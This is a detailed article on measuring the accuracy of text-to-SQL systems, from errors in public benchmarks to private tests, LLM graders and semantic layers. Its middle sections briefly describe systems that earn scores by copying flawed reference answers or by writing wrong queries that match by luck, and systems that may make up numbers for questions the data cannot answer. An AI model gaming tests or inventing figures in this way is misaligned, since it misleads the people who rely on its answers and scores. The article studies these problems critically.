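Some of these mistakes are the silent errors that the benchmarks are supposed to catch. Four of the Spider 2.0-Snow reference queries contain the kind of fan-out that turned the shop's 300 into 500. Another question is about the weather around latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function takes the longitude first, but the reference query puts the latitude first, so it searches for weather in north-western Ukraine.

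The audit had three stages:

1. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model examined each question. It could run up to 30 rounds of checks against the database, and then wrote a report on whether the question, the note and the query were sound. This cost 44 cents per question for BIRD and $1.11 for Spider 2.0-Snow.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every question that the agent had flagged. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case. They upheld 228 of the agent's 274 objections on BIRD and 70 of its 79 on Spider 2.0-Snow.
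3. The researchers searched other questions on the same databases for mistakes of the kinds they had already found. For BIRD they also added the errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

This count includes 498 of BIRD Mini-Dev's 500 questions because two are duplicates. The Spider 2.0-Snow audit covered only the 121 questions with public reference queries, so the other 426 could be better or worse.

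The true error rates could be higher, because the researchers did not check every unflagged question by hand. The agent found 85.7% of the errors that Arcwise's experts reported in BIRD Mini-Dev. But when Zhu and Choi used a similar agent on BIRD's training questions and had experts check each question independently, the agent caught only 24.5% of the errors.

On the other hand, the definition of an error is broad. Seven of the Spider questions count as errors because the expected output has its quotation marks removed, which the question doesn't mention. Five of the BIRD questions count because the note leaves out some drivers who finished a Formula 1 race. Arcwise had found errors in only 32.3% of the same BIRD questions, but even that is a lot for a test that companies use to claim differences of two or three points.

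Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google (2026) examined apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and another benchmark, KaggleDBQA, and traced over two-thirds of them to flawed benchmark answers in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. Google competes on BIRD, so it gains if people blame the test for low scores, but the finding agrees with the academic audit.

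The Spider 2.0-Snow audit used the reference queries as they stood in August 2025, and XLANG Lab updated them on 29 October that year. If the updated queries were still as faulty as those in the audit, a system that wrote only correct queries could hardly score 96.7%. That score is therefore probably due partly to corrections in the update and partly to the best systems learning to produce the expected results even where those are wrong. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

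### How corrected answers changed the ranking

Annotation errors would matter less if they lowered every system's score by the same amount. To test this, Jin and colleagues checked 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them, 41 of which needed a new reference query. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. The changes ranged from a fall of 7% to a rise of 31%, relative to each system's original score. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and went from seventh place to joint first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. GSR improved slightly but dropped nine places because others improved much more.

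On average, the corrections changed a system's result from wrong to right on 16.4 of the 100 questions and from right to wrong on 8. Under the original benchmark, the average system had therefore been marked incorrectly on about a quarter of the questions, although the corrections raised its overall score by only about 8 points.

The 16 systems ranked in much the same order on the original 100 questions as on the full development set (rank correlation 0.85, where 1 is an identical order). Their rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions had a correlation of only 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few systems.

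Some scores rose and others fell because several reference queries counted rows where they should have counted distinct items, as in the shop's question about refunded orders. CHESS had lost marks for counting correctly, while SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56% to 52%, had gained marks by making the same mistake as the annotators.

This habit can come from training. BIRD's training questions have similar errors, and Zhu and Choi found that a model trained on them counted distinct items correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. Training a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, on the uncorrected questions lowered its accuracy on corrected test questions by 5 to 7 points, while training it on corrected questions raised its accuracy by about as much. Training a system to score well on the original benchmark may therefore make it worse at answering real questions.

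The new ranking has limits too. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so small differences between the systems mean little. The researchers revised each correction up to three times to reach agreement with their o3-based agent, and this process may favour systems that interpret questions the way o3 does. Most of the 16 systems are now several model generations old. The re-test is good evidence that the old ranking was unreliable, but it isn't a guide to which product to buy.

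### Wrong queries that match by luck

A false positive is a wrong query that returns the same result as the reference query on the test database. The shop's October query was one, because its missing status filter made no difference in a month with no cancelled orders. The join that inflated September revenue to 500 would also have returned the correct 300 if no order had more than one refund.

Jin and colleagues found a less obvious case in a question about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the reference query sorts them character by character, so "11:00.365" comes before "2:05.000" and looks like the faster lap. No lap in the test data exposed the error. After the researchers added a lap of just over 11 minutes, sorting by text and sorting by time gave different answers.

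Zhu and Choi measured how often such matches earn a model a reward during reinforcement learning. They ran the rewarded queries through VeriEQL, a program that shows two queries are not equivalent by finding a small database on which they give different results. Over 300 training steps, VeriEQL rejected 28.8% to 38.4% of the rewarded queries, averaging 32.8%. The rate did not fall as the model improved.

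In one typical case, the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the generated query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of the customer's orders contained a single item.

Subtracting a third from every leaderboard score would be a mistake, because the 32.8% comes from a model in training and VeriEQL accepts any small database that the schema seems to allow, including some that would never occur in practice. VeriEQL also misses some differences between queries, since it tries only databases with up to two rows per table and returns no result for some kinds of query. In their re-test, Jin and colleagues needed to add rows to the database for only 6 of the 100 questions, and the ranking was nearly the same without those rows.

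A better test is to run both queries on several databases. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates databases with duplicates, missing values and other awkward cases, then shows the user one on which the two queries give different results. Few published scores come from a test like this. An organisation building its own test can do something similar by including an order with two refunds, a cancelled order in each month and a few missing values.

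### What "human-level" means

BIRD's leaderboard includes a human score of 92.96%, which it attributes to data engineers and database students. In 2026, Zhu and Choi announced that their model had matched this score. They trained Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.6 model on about 2,500 BIRD questions that SQL experts had checked and corrected. They had found at least one error in 61% of the questions they examined. They also reduced the reward when VeriEQL rejected a matching query, and penalised the model when it didn't check its work against the background notes.

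They tested the model on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. One has corrected questions, notes and reference queries. The other has corrected reference queries but keeps the original questions and notes, including the misleading ones. The scores are execution accuracy, in percent:

| System | Everything corrected | Only reference queries corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Choi's model, one answer | 93.8 | 91.4 |
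| Zhu and Choi's model, most common of 16 answers | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| OpenSearch-SQL with GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 82.9 |

The training worked. A single answer costs about 3.5 cents and the 16 answers cost 56 cents, which Zhu and colleagues put at 12–15% of the cost of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Both were less accurate on the same questions.

But "human-level" here means only that the model's score was not significantly lower than the human score of 92.96%. Zhu and Choi treated that score as a fixed target and tested their model on 498 questions, few enough that any score above roughly 91% would pass. The post with Thinking Machines describes the model as exceeding the human mark, but the model's 93.0% is less than one question higher.

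The people and the model also answered different questions. The human score comes from BIRD's hidden test set and the model's from the corrected Mini-Dev, so Zhu and Choi call the human score a proxy. If the hidden set has as many errors as Mini-Dev had before correction, careful engineers should often have disagreed with the reference queries, yet they matched about 93% of them. Either the hidden set is much cleaner, or the engineers followed the same conventions as the people who wrote the reference queries. The engineers' score on the corrected questions is unknown and might well be higher.

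The result also doesn't show that the model can do an analyst's job. The questions came with notes that supplied the necessary rules, and the databases were far simpler than a company's warehouse. Zhu and Choi also trained another model, Qwen3-235B, on the same corrected questions with a simpler reward. It scored 88.75% on the fully corrected BIRD questions but only 37.04% on the 135 Spider 2.0 questions that use SQLite. It reached 55.58% on Spider 2.0-Snow, but needed 128 attempts per question. On EntSQL, which uses real company rules, human experts were about four times as accurate as the best agent.

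Most of the model's remaining errors on corrected BIRD are disagreements about what the question means. Zhu and Choi examined 64 failures and judged that in 44 of them (69%) the model had chosen a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. For example, a question about "Fresno schools" could mean the city or the county. Another asked for a ratio, and the reference query returned it as a percentage. They were judging their own model, so 69% may be too high, but the examples are convincing. Above about 93%, a higher score on this benchmark probably depends more on guessing the annotators' intentions than on writing better SQL.

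The same team audited BIRD, helped correct the test questions, and trained the model that ranked first, and an AI lab at the investment firm Bridgewater sponsored the work. The team therefore has an interest in the result, but it has published the data and code, so others can repeat the test.

### Questions to ask about a published score

- Which benchmark is it, which set of questions within it, and which version of the reference queries?
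- Who ran the test, and do they sell the system?
- Could the developers see the correct answers while they were building the system?
- What did the system receive besides the question? Background notes, or a list of the right tables, can add many points.
- How many attempts did it make per question, and what did each final answer cost?
- How did the marking program decide that two results matched, and did it use more than one database?
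- How many questions were there? With 500, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.
- If the claim is "human-level", which people took the test, and did they answer the same questions?
- How closely do the schema and the questions resemble the ones the system will face in use? If they differ much, only a test on the organisation's own questions will give a useful figure.

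## Testing a system on an organisation's own questions

A private test works like a public benchmark, except that the organisation supplies the questions, the data and the correct answers. Scores on the two can be very different. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues (2026) tested seven published systems on 359 questions about two databases belonging to their employer, Kensho, which sells financial data services. More than 99% of the generated queries ran, but no system got more than half the answers right on either database. CHESS, which had scored 66.69% on the public benchmark BIRD, got 35.6% on the database of company accounts.

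Kensho's tables store codes instead of words. A query for annual revenue has to filter on item 28 and period type 1, and most of the failed queries used a wrong code. Kensho's own system scored 68.8% on company accounts and 65.2% on a database of mergers and other deals. Kensho adapted the rival systems itself, so the results may overstate its lead, but a buyer who relied on BIRD scores would still have expected far higher accuracy.

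### Collecting the questions

The best source of test questions is a log of what people have already asked. Kensho drew its questions from six months of logs, removed duplicates, and chose a mix that covered different tables, subjects and levels of difficulty.

A new system has no log of users' questions to test it on. *Best Practices for Evaluating Cortex Agents*, a Snowflake guide by Reini, Botwick and Orimoloye, recommends giving future users a prototype and saving what they type. At Anthropic, Claude drafts questions from the company's dashboards, and a person checks them. For rarer subjects, Claude reads product plans and table descriptions and invents plausible questions. Whenever a user corrects the agent, the correction also becomes a candidate test question. Invented questions are probably clearer than real ones, so a test built only from them may overstate the system's accuracy.

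People also ask the same thing in different ways, such as "What was revenue in September?" and "How much did we sell last month?" Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent*, the manual for its data agent, suggests testing two to four phrasings of each question.

A mix chosen for coverage doesn't give the accuracy that users experience. Suppose 90% of live questions are routine and the system gets 98% of them right, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 70% right. Users then see

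0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

A test with equal numbers of routine and hard questions would give an accuracy of 84%. Both figures are useful, but estimating accuracy in everyday use from such a test requires weighting the results for each kind of question by how often people ask it.

The test should also contain a few questions that the data cannot answer. For the shop, one such question is "What was our profit in September?", because neither table records costs. Kensho acknowledges that its test leans towards questions that experts know how to answer in SQL. A test with only answerable questions doesn't show whether the system reports that it has no answer or makes up a number.

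### Writing and reviewing the correct answers

For each question, someone who knows both SQL and the business area writes a reference query, and a second expert reviews it. At Kensho this took about 30 minutes per question, including two or three rounds of review, so 359 questions would take about 180 hours. The review matters because even well-known public benchmarks contain many annotation errors.

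A review can also show that the organisation hasn't agreed on a definition. If one expert writes 300 for September revenue and the other subtracts refunds and gets 250, the shop needs to decide how to define revenue before it can test anything that depends on that definition.

Databricks has a button that lets the system write the reference queries, and another that saves the agent's answer as the new correct one. Databricks tells users to review the generated SQL. This review needs care, because if a hurried reviewer accepts 360 for September, the test will count that mistake as correct from then on.

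The system must not have access to the reference queries during the test, but many systems store old questions with their correct SQL as examples for the model. Snowflake's text-to-SQL product makes a temporary copy of the system's settings and removes the test queries from the copy, according to its documentation, *Cortex Analyst evaluations*. Kensho kept its 45 example queries separate from the test questions and made sure the two sets did not mention the same companies.

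### Fixing the data to a date

On 30 September, the correct answer to "How much has the shop refunded?" was 20. After a refund on 5 October, it was 50. A test that stored 20 as the expected answer would then mark a correct answer wrong.

Microsoft's instructions for testing its Fabric data agent pair the question "Total sales outside of the US" with the expected answer 19,968,887.95. This works because the sample data never changes, but in a live database the figure would soon be wrong. Anthropic ties each test question to a snapshot date or to a table whose past records stay the same, or has the grader judge the query instead of the number. Running a reference query alongside the system's query also keeps the expected answer current, as long as the definition behind it hasn't changed.

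The snapshot should include the warehouse's old copies and half-empty tables. If the shop removed `orders_sept` before the test, the test would not show whether the system uses it by mistake.

Snowflake advises replacing phrases such as "last quarter" in test questions with exact dates, which keeps the results comparable over time. But users do say "last month", which a system could take as the last complete calendar month or the last 30 days. A test can cover this by keeping a few such questions and telling the system which date to treat as today.

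### Deciding what counts as a match

Suppose someone asks which orders have had a refund. The reference query returns order O2, and the system returns O2 but also returns the refunded amount, 50. Databricks would mark this wrong because of the extra column. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's grader can accept extra columns that don't affect the answer.

The choice of what counts as a correct answer can change a score more than a new model would. Kensho's staff reviewed their system's failures and found that many had the right values but one inessential column too many or too few. Counting those as correct raised accuracy from 68.8% to about 85% on company accounts, and from 65.2% to about 76% on deals. The higher figure is probably fairer when a person reads the answer, but an unexpected column may be a real failure when a program feeds the result into another system.

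The test also needs a rule for how closely numbers must match. Databricks accepts numbers that agree after rounding to four significant digits, so 12,346,000 and 12,354,000 count as equal. Kensho allows a difference of about one part in a million. Four digits are enough for most discussions of sales but not for closing the accounts.

Comparing results doesn't catch a wrong query that returns the right number by luck. *SQLMorph* (2026) also criticises pass-or-fail marking because it doesn't show which part of a query went wrong. Some tools therefore test parts of the answer separately. *How to run evals for Conversational Analytics agents* (Grinevskaja and Meyers, 2026) describes Google's Prism, which can check for particular text in the SQL, a particular row in the result, the number of rows and the response time. In the shop example, a check that every revenue query contains `status = 'paid'`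 would catch the faulty October query that happened to return 150.

### Checking the model that marks the answers

Fixed rules cannot settle every case, so many organisations use a language model to decide the rest. Kensho's marking program compares the structure of the two queries, then their results, and leaves about 40% of comparisons to a model. Kensho staff checked 50 of the model's decisions and agreed with 47.

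Sometimes a grader is much less accurate than its users realise. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines a system that writes and checks test questions about a telecom company's customers. Analysts had noticed that its grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, kept rejecting good queries. The researchers re-marked the queries for 234 questions, most of which the grader had rejected, and judged 192 right and 42 wrong. The grader had rejected 148 of the 192 right queries and accepted 6 of the 42 wrong ones, so it agreed with the researchers on only 80 of the 234.

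Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares that number with the agreement expected by chance. Two markers who handed out the same numbers of passes and fails at random would agree on about 74 of the 234:

κ = (80 − 74) / (234 − 74) ≈ 0.04

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On 200 questions picked at random, the grader had a kappa of 0.42, which is better than chance but still poor. Two people who independently marked the same questions had a kappa of 0.87.

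Most of the false rejections involved one column, which graded customers from A to E, with z for "not provided". The grader treated only A to D as valid and rejected queries for including "invalid grades", although no question required excluding them. Hiding the query results from the grader raised kappa on the 234 questions from 0.04 to 0.37, but the grader then accepted 60% of the wrong queries. Better models graded more reliably. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, scored 0.72 on those questions and 0.94 on the random sample, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 1/300 of the cost.

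Kappa is more informative than the plain percentage of agreement because a good system gets most answers right. If 95% are right, a grader that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but it catches no errors and its kappa is 0.

Liu and colleagues check their grader against new human marks whenever the schema or the model version changes. The grader can also change without the organisation doing anything. On 13 October 2026, Snowflake moved its default grader to a newer Claude model and warned that scores could shift. Snowflake recommends keeping the grader on one version so that a change in the score reflects a change in the system.

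### How many questions are enough

Suppose the system gets 57 of 60 questions right, a score of 95%. A different 60 questions would probably have given a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the score, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 60, this gives (0.982 ± 0.064) / 1.064, or about 86% to 98%. The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 89.5% to 100.5%, which has an impossible upper limit.

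An organisation that asks 1,000 questions a day at 95% accuracy gets about 50 wrong answers a day. The test of 60 questions is consistent with anything from 17 to 137:

| Correct answers | 95% interval | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% | 9 to 236 |
| 57 of 60 | 86% to 98% | 17 to 137 |
| 190 of 200 | 91% to 97% | 27 to 90 |
| 475 of 500 | 93% to 97% | 34 to 73 |

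To plan a test, the simpler formula is good enough. For a margin of error m, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = z² p(1 − p) / m²

If the expected accuracy is 95%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 73 questions, and a margin of 2 points requires about 457. At Kensho's rate of 30 minutes per question, those tests would take about 37 and 229 hours of expert time.

These calculations assume that the test questions are independent and randomly sampled from what people ask. Phrasings of the same question are not independent, so 15 questions in four phrasings each give much less information than 60 different questions. Repeated phrasings are still worth including, but the sample size in the formula should be the number of distinct questions.

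Anthropic found that using more than a few dozen questions per business area did little to improve how well test scores predicted accuracy in live use. A few dozen are probably enough to find missing notes and misunderstood terms, but too few to tell 95% accuracy from 90%.

### Setting a pass mark for each business area

A system can score 95% overall and still do much worse in one area, so each area needs its own pass mark. At Anthropic, the person responsible for an area couldn't announce the agent to colleagues until it passed a threshold, initially about 90%, on that area's questions. This forced the team to fix its notes before users ran into the errors.

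Luck plays a large part in whether a system passes a small test. If an area has 30 questions, a 90% threshold means 27 right answers. A system with a true accuracy of 80% would reach that about one time in eight, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would miss it about one time in three. An area where mistakes are costly, such as finance, therefore needs either more questions or a higher threshold.

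Reini and colleagues advise setting thresholds from the system's scores over several earlier runs, because if the target is too high, good changes fail and people stop trusting the test. That makes sense for detecting when the system gets worse, but it is a poor way to decide whether to launch, because past scores don't show how many wrong answers the finance team can accept.

Vendors also disagree about what a perfect score means. Anthropic advises that accuracy on the test questions should be close to 100%, while Reini and colleagues take a score of 100% as a sign that the questions are too easy. Both can be right if the organisation keeps two sets of questions. The system should nearly always pass a set of routine questions with settled answers, and a second set should be hard enough that scores can still rise when a change helps.

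### Testing again after every change

Anthropic's account from June 2026 shows how quickly a good score can go out of date. Anthropic tested its own model on its own data, but the tests cover more of the system's lifetime than a single score does.

Written guidance raised the agent's score from at most 21% to above 95%, and to about 99% in some areas. The guidance is a set of files that the agent reads when it needs them. The files cover what each table contains, which records to leave out, which sources to try first and which mistakes an experienced analyst would warn about.

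The guidance almost certainly made a big difference, because the gap between 21% and 95% is so large. It is less certain that accuracy in use would be 95%. The team corrected its notes when the agent failed test questions, so the notes probably fit those questions better than new ones. Anthropic warns that such tests reveal gaps but don't measure live performance. It also doesn't report how many questions it used, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reports Claude Now Handles 95% of Internal Analytics Queries* repeated the figures without an independent test.

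The score fell to about 65% within a month because the company's tables and definitions changed daily and nobody was updating the notes. At 1,000 questions a day, a drop like that would raise the number of wrong answers from 50 to 350. Anthropic then moved the notes into the same code repository as the programs that build the tables. An automatic check now flags any change to a reporting table that leaves the notes unchanged, and about 90% of changes to reporting tables now include an update to the notes.

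The test also helped the team decide what to build. Giving the agent search access to thousands of old queries changed accuracy by less than one point, so the team checked whether it had improved on the questions whose answers were in those queries. It had not, so the team stopped treating access to past queries as the bottleneck and redirected months of planned work.

Old queries can still be useful. Kensho gives its system the three most similar examples from a collection of only 27 for company accounts and 18 for deals. Experts wrote each example and explained the reasoning behind it. When Kensho removed the examples, accuracy fell by 11 points on company accounts and 25 on deals. Anthropic reports that its old queries helped once the team condensed them into organised notes, but having a model write metric definitions directly from the raw tables and query logs made the results worse.

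Adding guidance can also reduce accuracy. Anthropic lengthened its notes in three successive rounds of revision, and accuracy fell each time. Because a test run takes about an hour, the team now runs one before and after every significant edit.

#### OpenAI's version of the test

OpenAI's tests focus on the figures and types of analysis that matter most to the company. Each question comes with a hand-written reference query. The test sends the question to the part of the agent that writes SQL, runs the resulting query, and compares its SQL and data with those of the reference query. A model then gives a score and an explanation. OpenAI runs these tests continuously during development, much as programmers run automated tests on their code.

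Anthropic's tests cover more of the unusual questions, while OpenAI's should be good at detecting when a change breaks an important figure. OpenAI's method also includes a reference query, which can be compared with the generated query when a wrong query returns the right result by luck. But OpenAI has published no scores, so outsiders can judge only the method.

#### Reading a change in the score

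After a change, it helps to compare the answers question by question. Suppose a revision of the notes fixes two of the 60 answers and breaks six, so the score falls from 57 to 53. If the revision had no real effect and the eight changes were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The lower score alone is weak evidence that the revision did harm, but the six broken answers are worth reading because they may share a cause.

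Language models also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Snowflake therefore recommends running the whole test several times to learn the normal range of scores before setting an alarm. A question that fails every time usually points to missing information, while one that passes and fails at random is often ambiguous or needs clearer instructions.

Reini and colleagues advise running the test at least once a day even if nobody has edited the system, because the model or the data may have changed. Storing each result with the date and the versions of the model and the notes also helps. Anthropic keeps these records in a warehouse table, so it can look up when a score began to fall.

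### Watching the system in live use

Live questions arrive without reference queries. Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, argue that most systems therefore go unchecked after launch and can get worse without anyone noticing. Organisations rely on indirect signals instead:

| Signal | Who describes it | Example of an error it can miss |
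|---|---|---|
| Users correct an answer or mark it as wrong | Anthropic, Databricks | A wrong number that looks normal to the user |
| The share of answers that use governed definitions falls | Anthropic | The right definition with the wrong dates |
| Results are empty, unusually large or full of missing values | Sehanobish and colleagues | The shop's 360, which is one ordinary number |
| Users ask the same question again in other words | Sehanobish and colleagues | A wrong first answer that the user accepts |

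*Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that Anthropic's staff use in Slack. Anthropic logs which version of the notes the agent read, whether the user reacted with a thumbs-down or a correction, and any warnings about data quality. Every few hours, another agent searches company channels for phrases such as "that's the wrong table", drafts a correction to the notes and sends it to the person responsible for that area.

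Peng and Zhao found the second signal the most useful. It is the share of queries that go through the semantic layer, software that stores agreed metric definitions and builds queries from them. When the share drops in one area, either the notes for that area are out of date or people have started asking questions that the definitions don't cover. But a high share means only that the agent used approved definitions, which may not be the ones users meant.

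#### Errors that nobody reports

Users can only complain about errors they notice. A dashboard shows trends and related figures that can make a wrong number stand out. In Slack, a user may get a single number about something they rarely look at, and Peng and Zhao warn that they are then likely to accept it.

The number of complaints can stay the same while the system gets worse. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions a day, 5% of the answers are wrong, and users notice and report one wrong answer in five, or 10 a day. Then a new department starts using the system, and the error rate doubles to 10%. Because the newcomers don't know the data well, users now notice and report only one wrong answer in ten. That is still 10 a day, but the number of unnoticed errors has risen from 40 to 90.

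Arif and Singh propose filling this gap with a model that scores every live query from 0 to 100 without a reference query. The model compares the user's question, the system's rewording of it and the SQL, checking for instance whether the filters match. This could catch a query that ignores the word "September". But the scoring model has to assume that every table and column in the SQL is valid, so it would have no basis for marking down a query that uses the stale copy `orders_sept`. It would probably accept the 360 too, unless the rewording mentioned paid orders.

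*An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026) presents a tool that estimates accuracy on a whole set of questions without reference queries, by measuring how the questions differ from familiar ones. This could help an organisation choose between systems, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

The most direct check is to have an expert review a random sample of live answers, since the answers that attract complaints are not typical. Even a small sample would catch a large decline. If accuracy fell to 65%, as Anthropic's did, an expert who checked 60 answers would find about 39 correct, giving a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 76%. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% would take a much larger sample.

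An organisation can run this check every day for a few important figures. Anthropic has the agent answer questions about each area's main metrics and compares its answers with the official dashboard. It also requires a person to approve anything sent to the company's leadership.

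## Tying answers to agreed metric definitions

A metric definition is the agreed rule for computing a business figure such as revenue, including its sources, filters, dates and exclusions. An organisation can write the definition in a note and rely on the model to apply it, or put it in a semantic layer, which uses fixed rules to build that part of the query so the model doesn't have to write it.

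### How a semantic layer builds a query

A person first writes the definitions, usually in a text file. Each product has its own format, but a simplified file for the shop could look like this:

```yaml
tables:
  orders:
    key: order_id
    dimensions: [status, ordered_at]      # times in UTC
  refunds:
    join: orders on order_id              # one order, many refunds

metrics:
  revenue:
    description: Paid orders by order date, before refunds
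    synonyms: [sales, turnover]
    calculate: SUM(orders.amount)
    filter: orders.status = 'paid'
    date: orders.ordered_at
  refunded:
    description: Refunds on paid orders, by the date of the order
    calculate: SUM(refunds.amount)
    filter: orders.status = 'paid'
    date: orders.ordered_at
  net_revenue:
    description: Revenue after refunds
    calculate: revenue - refunded
```

The top half describes the tables. A dimension is a property that users can filter or group by, such as an order's status or date. The bottom half defines the metrics.

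Suppose someone asks, "How much did we make in September after refunds?"

1. The model reads the names, descriptions and synonyms in the file and picks `net_revenue`.
2. It converts "September" into a start and an end date and sends the software a short request with the metric and the dates. It writes no SQL.
3. The software looks up the definition and writes the query:

```sql
SELECT
  (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
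   WHERE status = 'paid'
     AND ordered_at >= '2026-09-01' AND ordered_at < '2026-10-01')
  -
  (SELECT COALESCE(SUM(r.amount), 0)
   FROM refunds r JOIN orders o ON o.order_id = r.order_id
   WHERE o.status = 'paid'
     AND o.ordered_at >= '2026-09-01' AND o.ordered_at < '2026-10-01')
  AS net_revenue;
```

4. The database returns 250.

The software adds up orders and refunds separately, so it counts O2's 200 only once, even though O2 has two refunds. It includes the status filter whether or not the user mentions cancellations, and it never reads the old copy `orders_sept`, because no definition refers to it. If the model requests a metric that isn't in the file, such as profit, the software returns an error before the database runs anything.

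Writing the file also forces the shop to settle details that people might skip in conversation. The definition above subtracts a refund from the month of the original order. If `refunded` used the refund date instead, September's net revenue would be 280 and October's would fall from 150 to 120. Both rules are reasonable, but the file can use only one of them to define `net_revenue`.

Ratios also need precise definitions. *Semantic layer*, from the manual of the analytics company ThoughtSpot, defines an example return rate as orders with a return divided by all orders except cancelled ones. The shop has four orders, one refunded and one cancelled, so its rate would be one in three if refunds counted as returns. Including the cancelled order would make it one in four.

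### Libraries of approved queries

A lighter approach is to store questions with SQL that a person has approved. When a user asks something similar, the model works from the stored query.

Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a library in which each entry has a name, a question and its SQL, and can also record who approved it and when. One sample entry answers "What was the profit from California last month?" Its SQL filters for the previous calendar month, which gives the model a precedent for interpreting the ambiguous phrase "last month".

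Databricks distinguishes between queries that guide the model and queries that the model must use unchanged, which its *Genie Agents concepts* calls trusted assets. These include queries with blanks for values such as dates. In the shop's case, the author could write the revenue query with its status filter and leave only the start and end dates for the model to fill in. When a chat response uses the exact text of such a query, Databricks labels the result a verified answer.

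The distinction matters because a model can introduce errors when it adapts a correct example. Suppose the library contains the revenue query that the shop's accountant approved, and someone asks for revenue after refunds. The model might add a join to the refunds table, producing a query that nobody has approved and that returns 350, as in the earlier example.

Libraries are easy to extend because the products suggest new entries. Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* says that its product proposes up to 10 entries at a time from past questions, favouring frequent ones and skipping very simple queries and those that resemble existing entries. According to Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent*, its product also looks for popular queries on the tables an agent uses, and a person accepts or rejects each one. But a popular query can be wrong. If half the shop's staff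 run a revenue query without the status filter, that query will probably be suggested. Snowflake warns that inaccurate entries can make its system less accurate.

A library of approved queries can also be a first step towards a semantic layer. In an example from Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries*, the product finds an approved query that counts active users, extracts its rule for "active", and suggests adding that rule to the definitions. The product can then use the same rule for questions about active users that no stored query covers.

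The best evidence that small libraries help is that accuracy fell when Kensho removed its worked examples. Those examples included an explanation of the reasoning, so a library with only questions and SQL might help less.

### The dbt Labs benchmark

In 2023, Juan Sequeda and colleagues at data.world, a company that sells data catalogues, published a set of test questions about a fictional insurer called ACME. Models got roughly 17% right without business context, according to Adrienne Vermorel's *LLM Accuracy With Semantic Layers*. The same year, dbt Labs tested GPT-4 on 11 of the questions. GPT-4 scored 32.7% when it wrote the SQL itself and 60.5% when it used the company's semantic layer.

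Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, repeated the test with newer models. Both work for dbt Labs, which sells the semantic layer. The questions range from the number of claims to the total loss on each claim, and each model answered each question 20 times by each method. The scores are in percent:

| Questions | Direct SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Semantic layer |
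|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that the layer could answer | 62.5 | 51.2 | 100 with both models |
| 3 that it could not answer | 70.0 | 100 | 0 with both models |
| All 11 on the original tables | 64.5 | 64.5 | 72.7 with both models |
| All 11 after adding three tables | 90.0 | 84.1 | 98.2 with Sonnet, 100 with GPT |

The layer failed on three questions because they needed a longer chain of joins than its query builder, MetricFlow, allows. Ganz and Perigaud asked a language model to add as few tables as possible so that the layer could answer every question. The model created three, each combining several of the original tables, and wrote their definitions. The new tables also raised the accuracy of direct SQL by 20 to 25 points, because the model no longer had to work out the hardest joins.

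The scores of 98% and 100% therefore show what a semantic layer can do when its authors know the questions in advance. In a company, someone has to write the definitions before hearing most of the questions. The test is also very small, because running 11 questions 20 times still covers only 11 questions. By the Wilson formula, even 11 correct out of 11 is consistent with a true accuracy of 74% on similar questions.

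The test favoured direct SQL by including the whole schema of 15 tables in the prompt, so the model didn't have to search for the right tables. Ganz and Perigaud acknowledge that this isn't practical for a larger database. Newer models would probably score higher with direct SQL, while the layer can't improve on its 100% for the questions it covered.

A competitor's result suggests that the benchmark mostly tests joins. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, ran the 11 questions on the original tables and got all 220 runs right. His company, Bodo.ai, makes PyDough, a language in which a model refers to relationships such as "a policy's premiums" and a compiler writes the SQL. Before the test, the system automatically built a map of the database by measuring every column (missing values, common values, ranges) and having a cheap model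 describe each one. For every question, it then wrote several candidate queries and used the result they agreed on, at about 1.5 cents per question.

Muller-Molina also noticed that four of the 11 questions depend on a table missing from the schema, so a model has to guess how policies connect to the people on them. This probably explains part of direct SQL's poor score. More importantly, a system with no company documents and no human definitions could answer all 11 questions, so none of them can depend on a rule only the company knows. The benchmark is good evidence that software handles joins more reliably than the two models did in early 2026. It doesn't show how well a semantic layer handles contested terms such as "active users".

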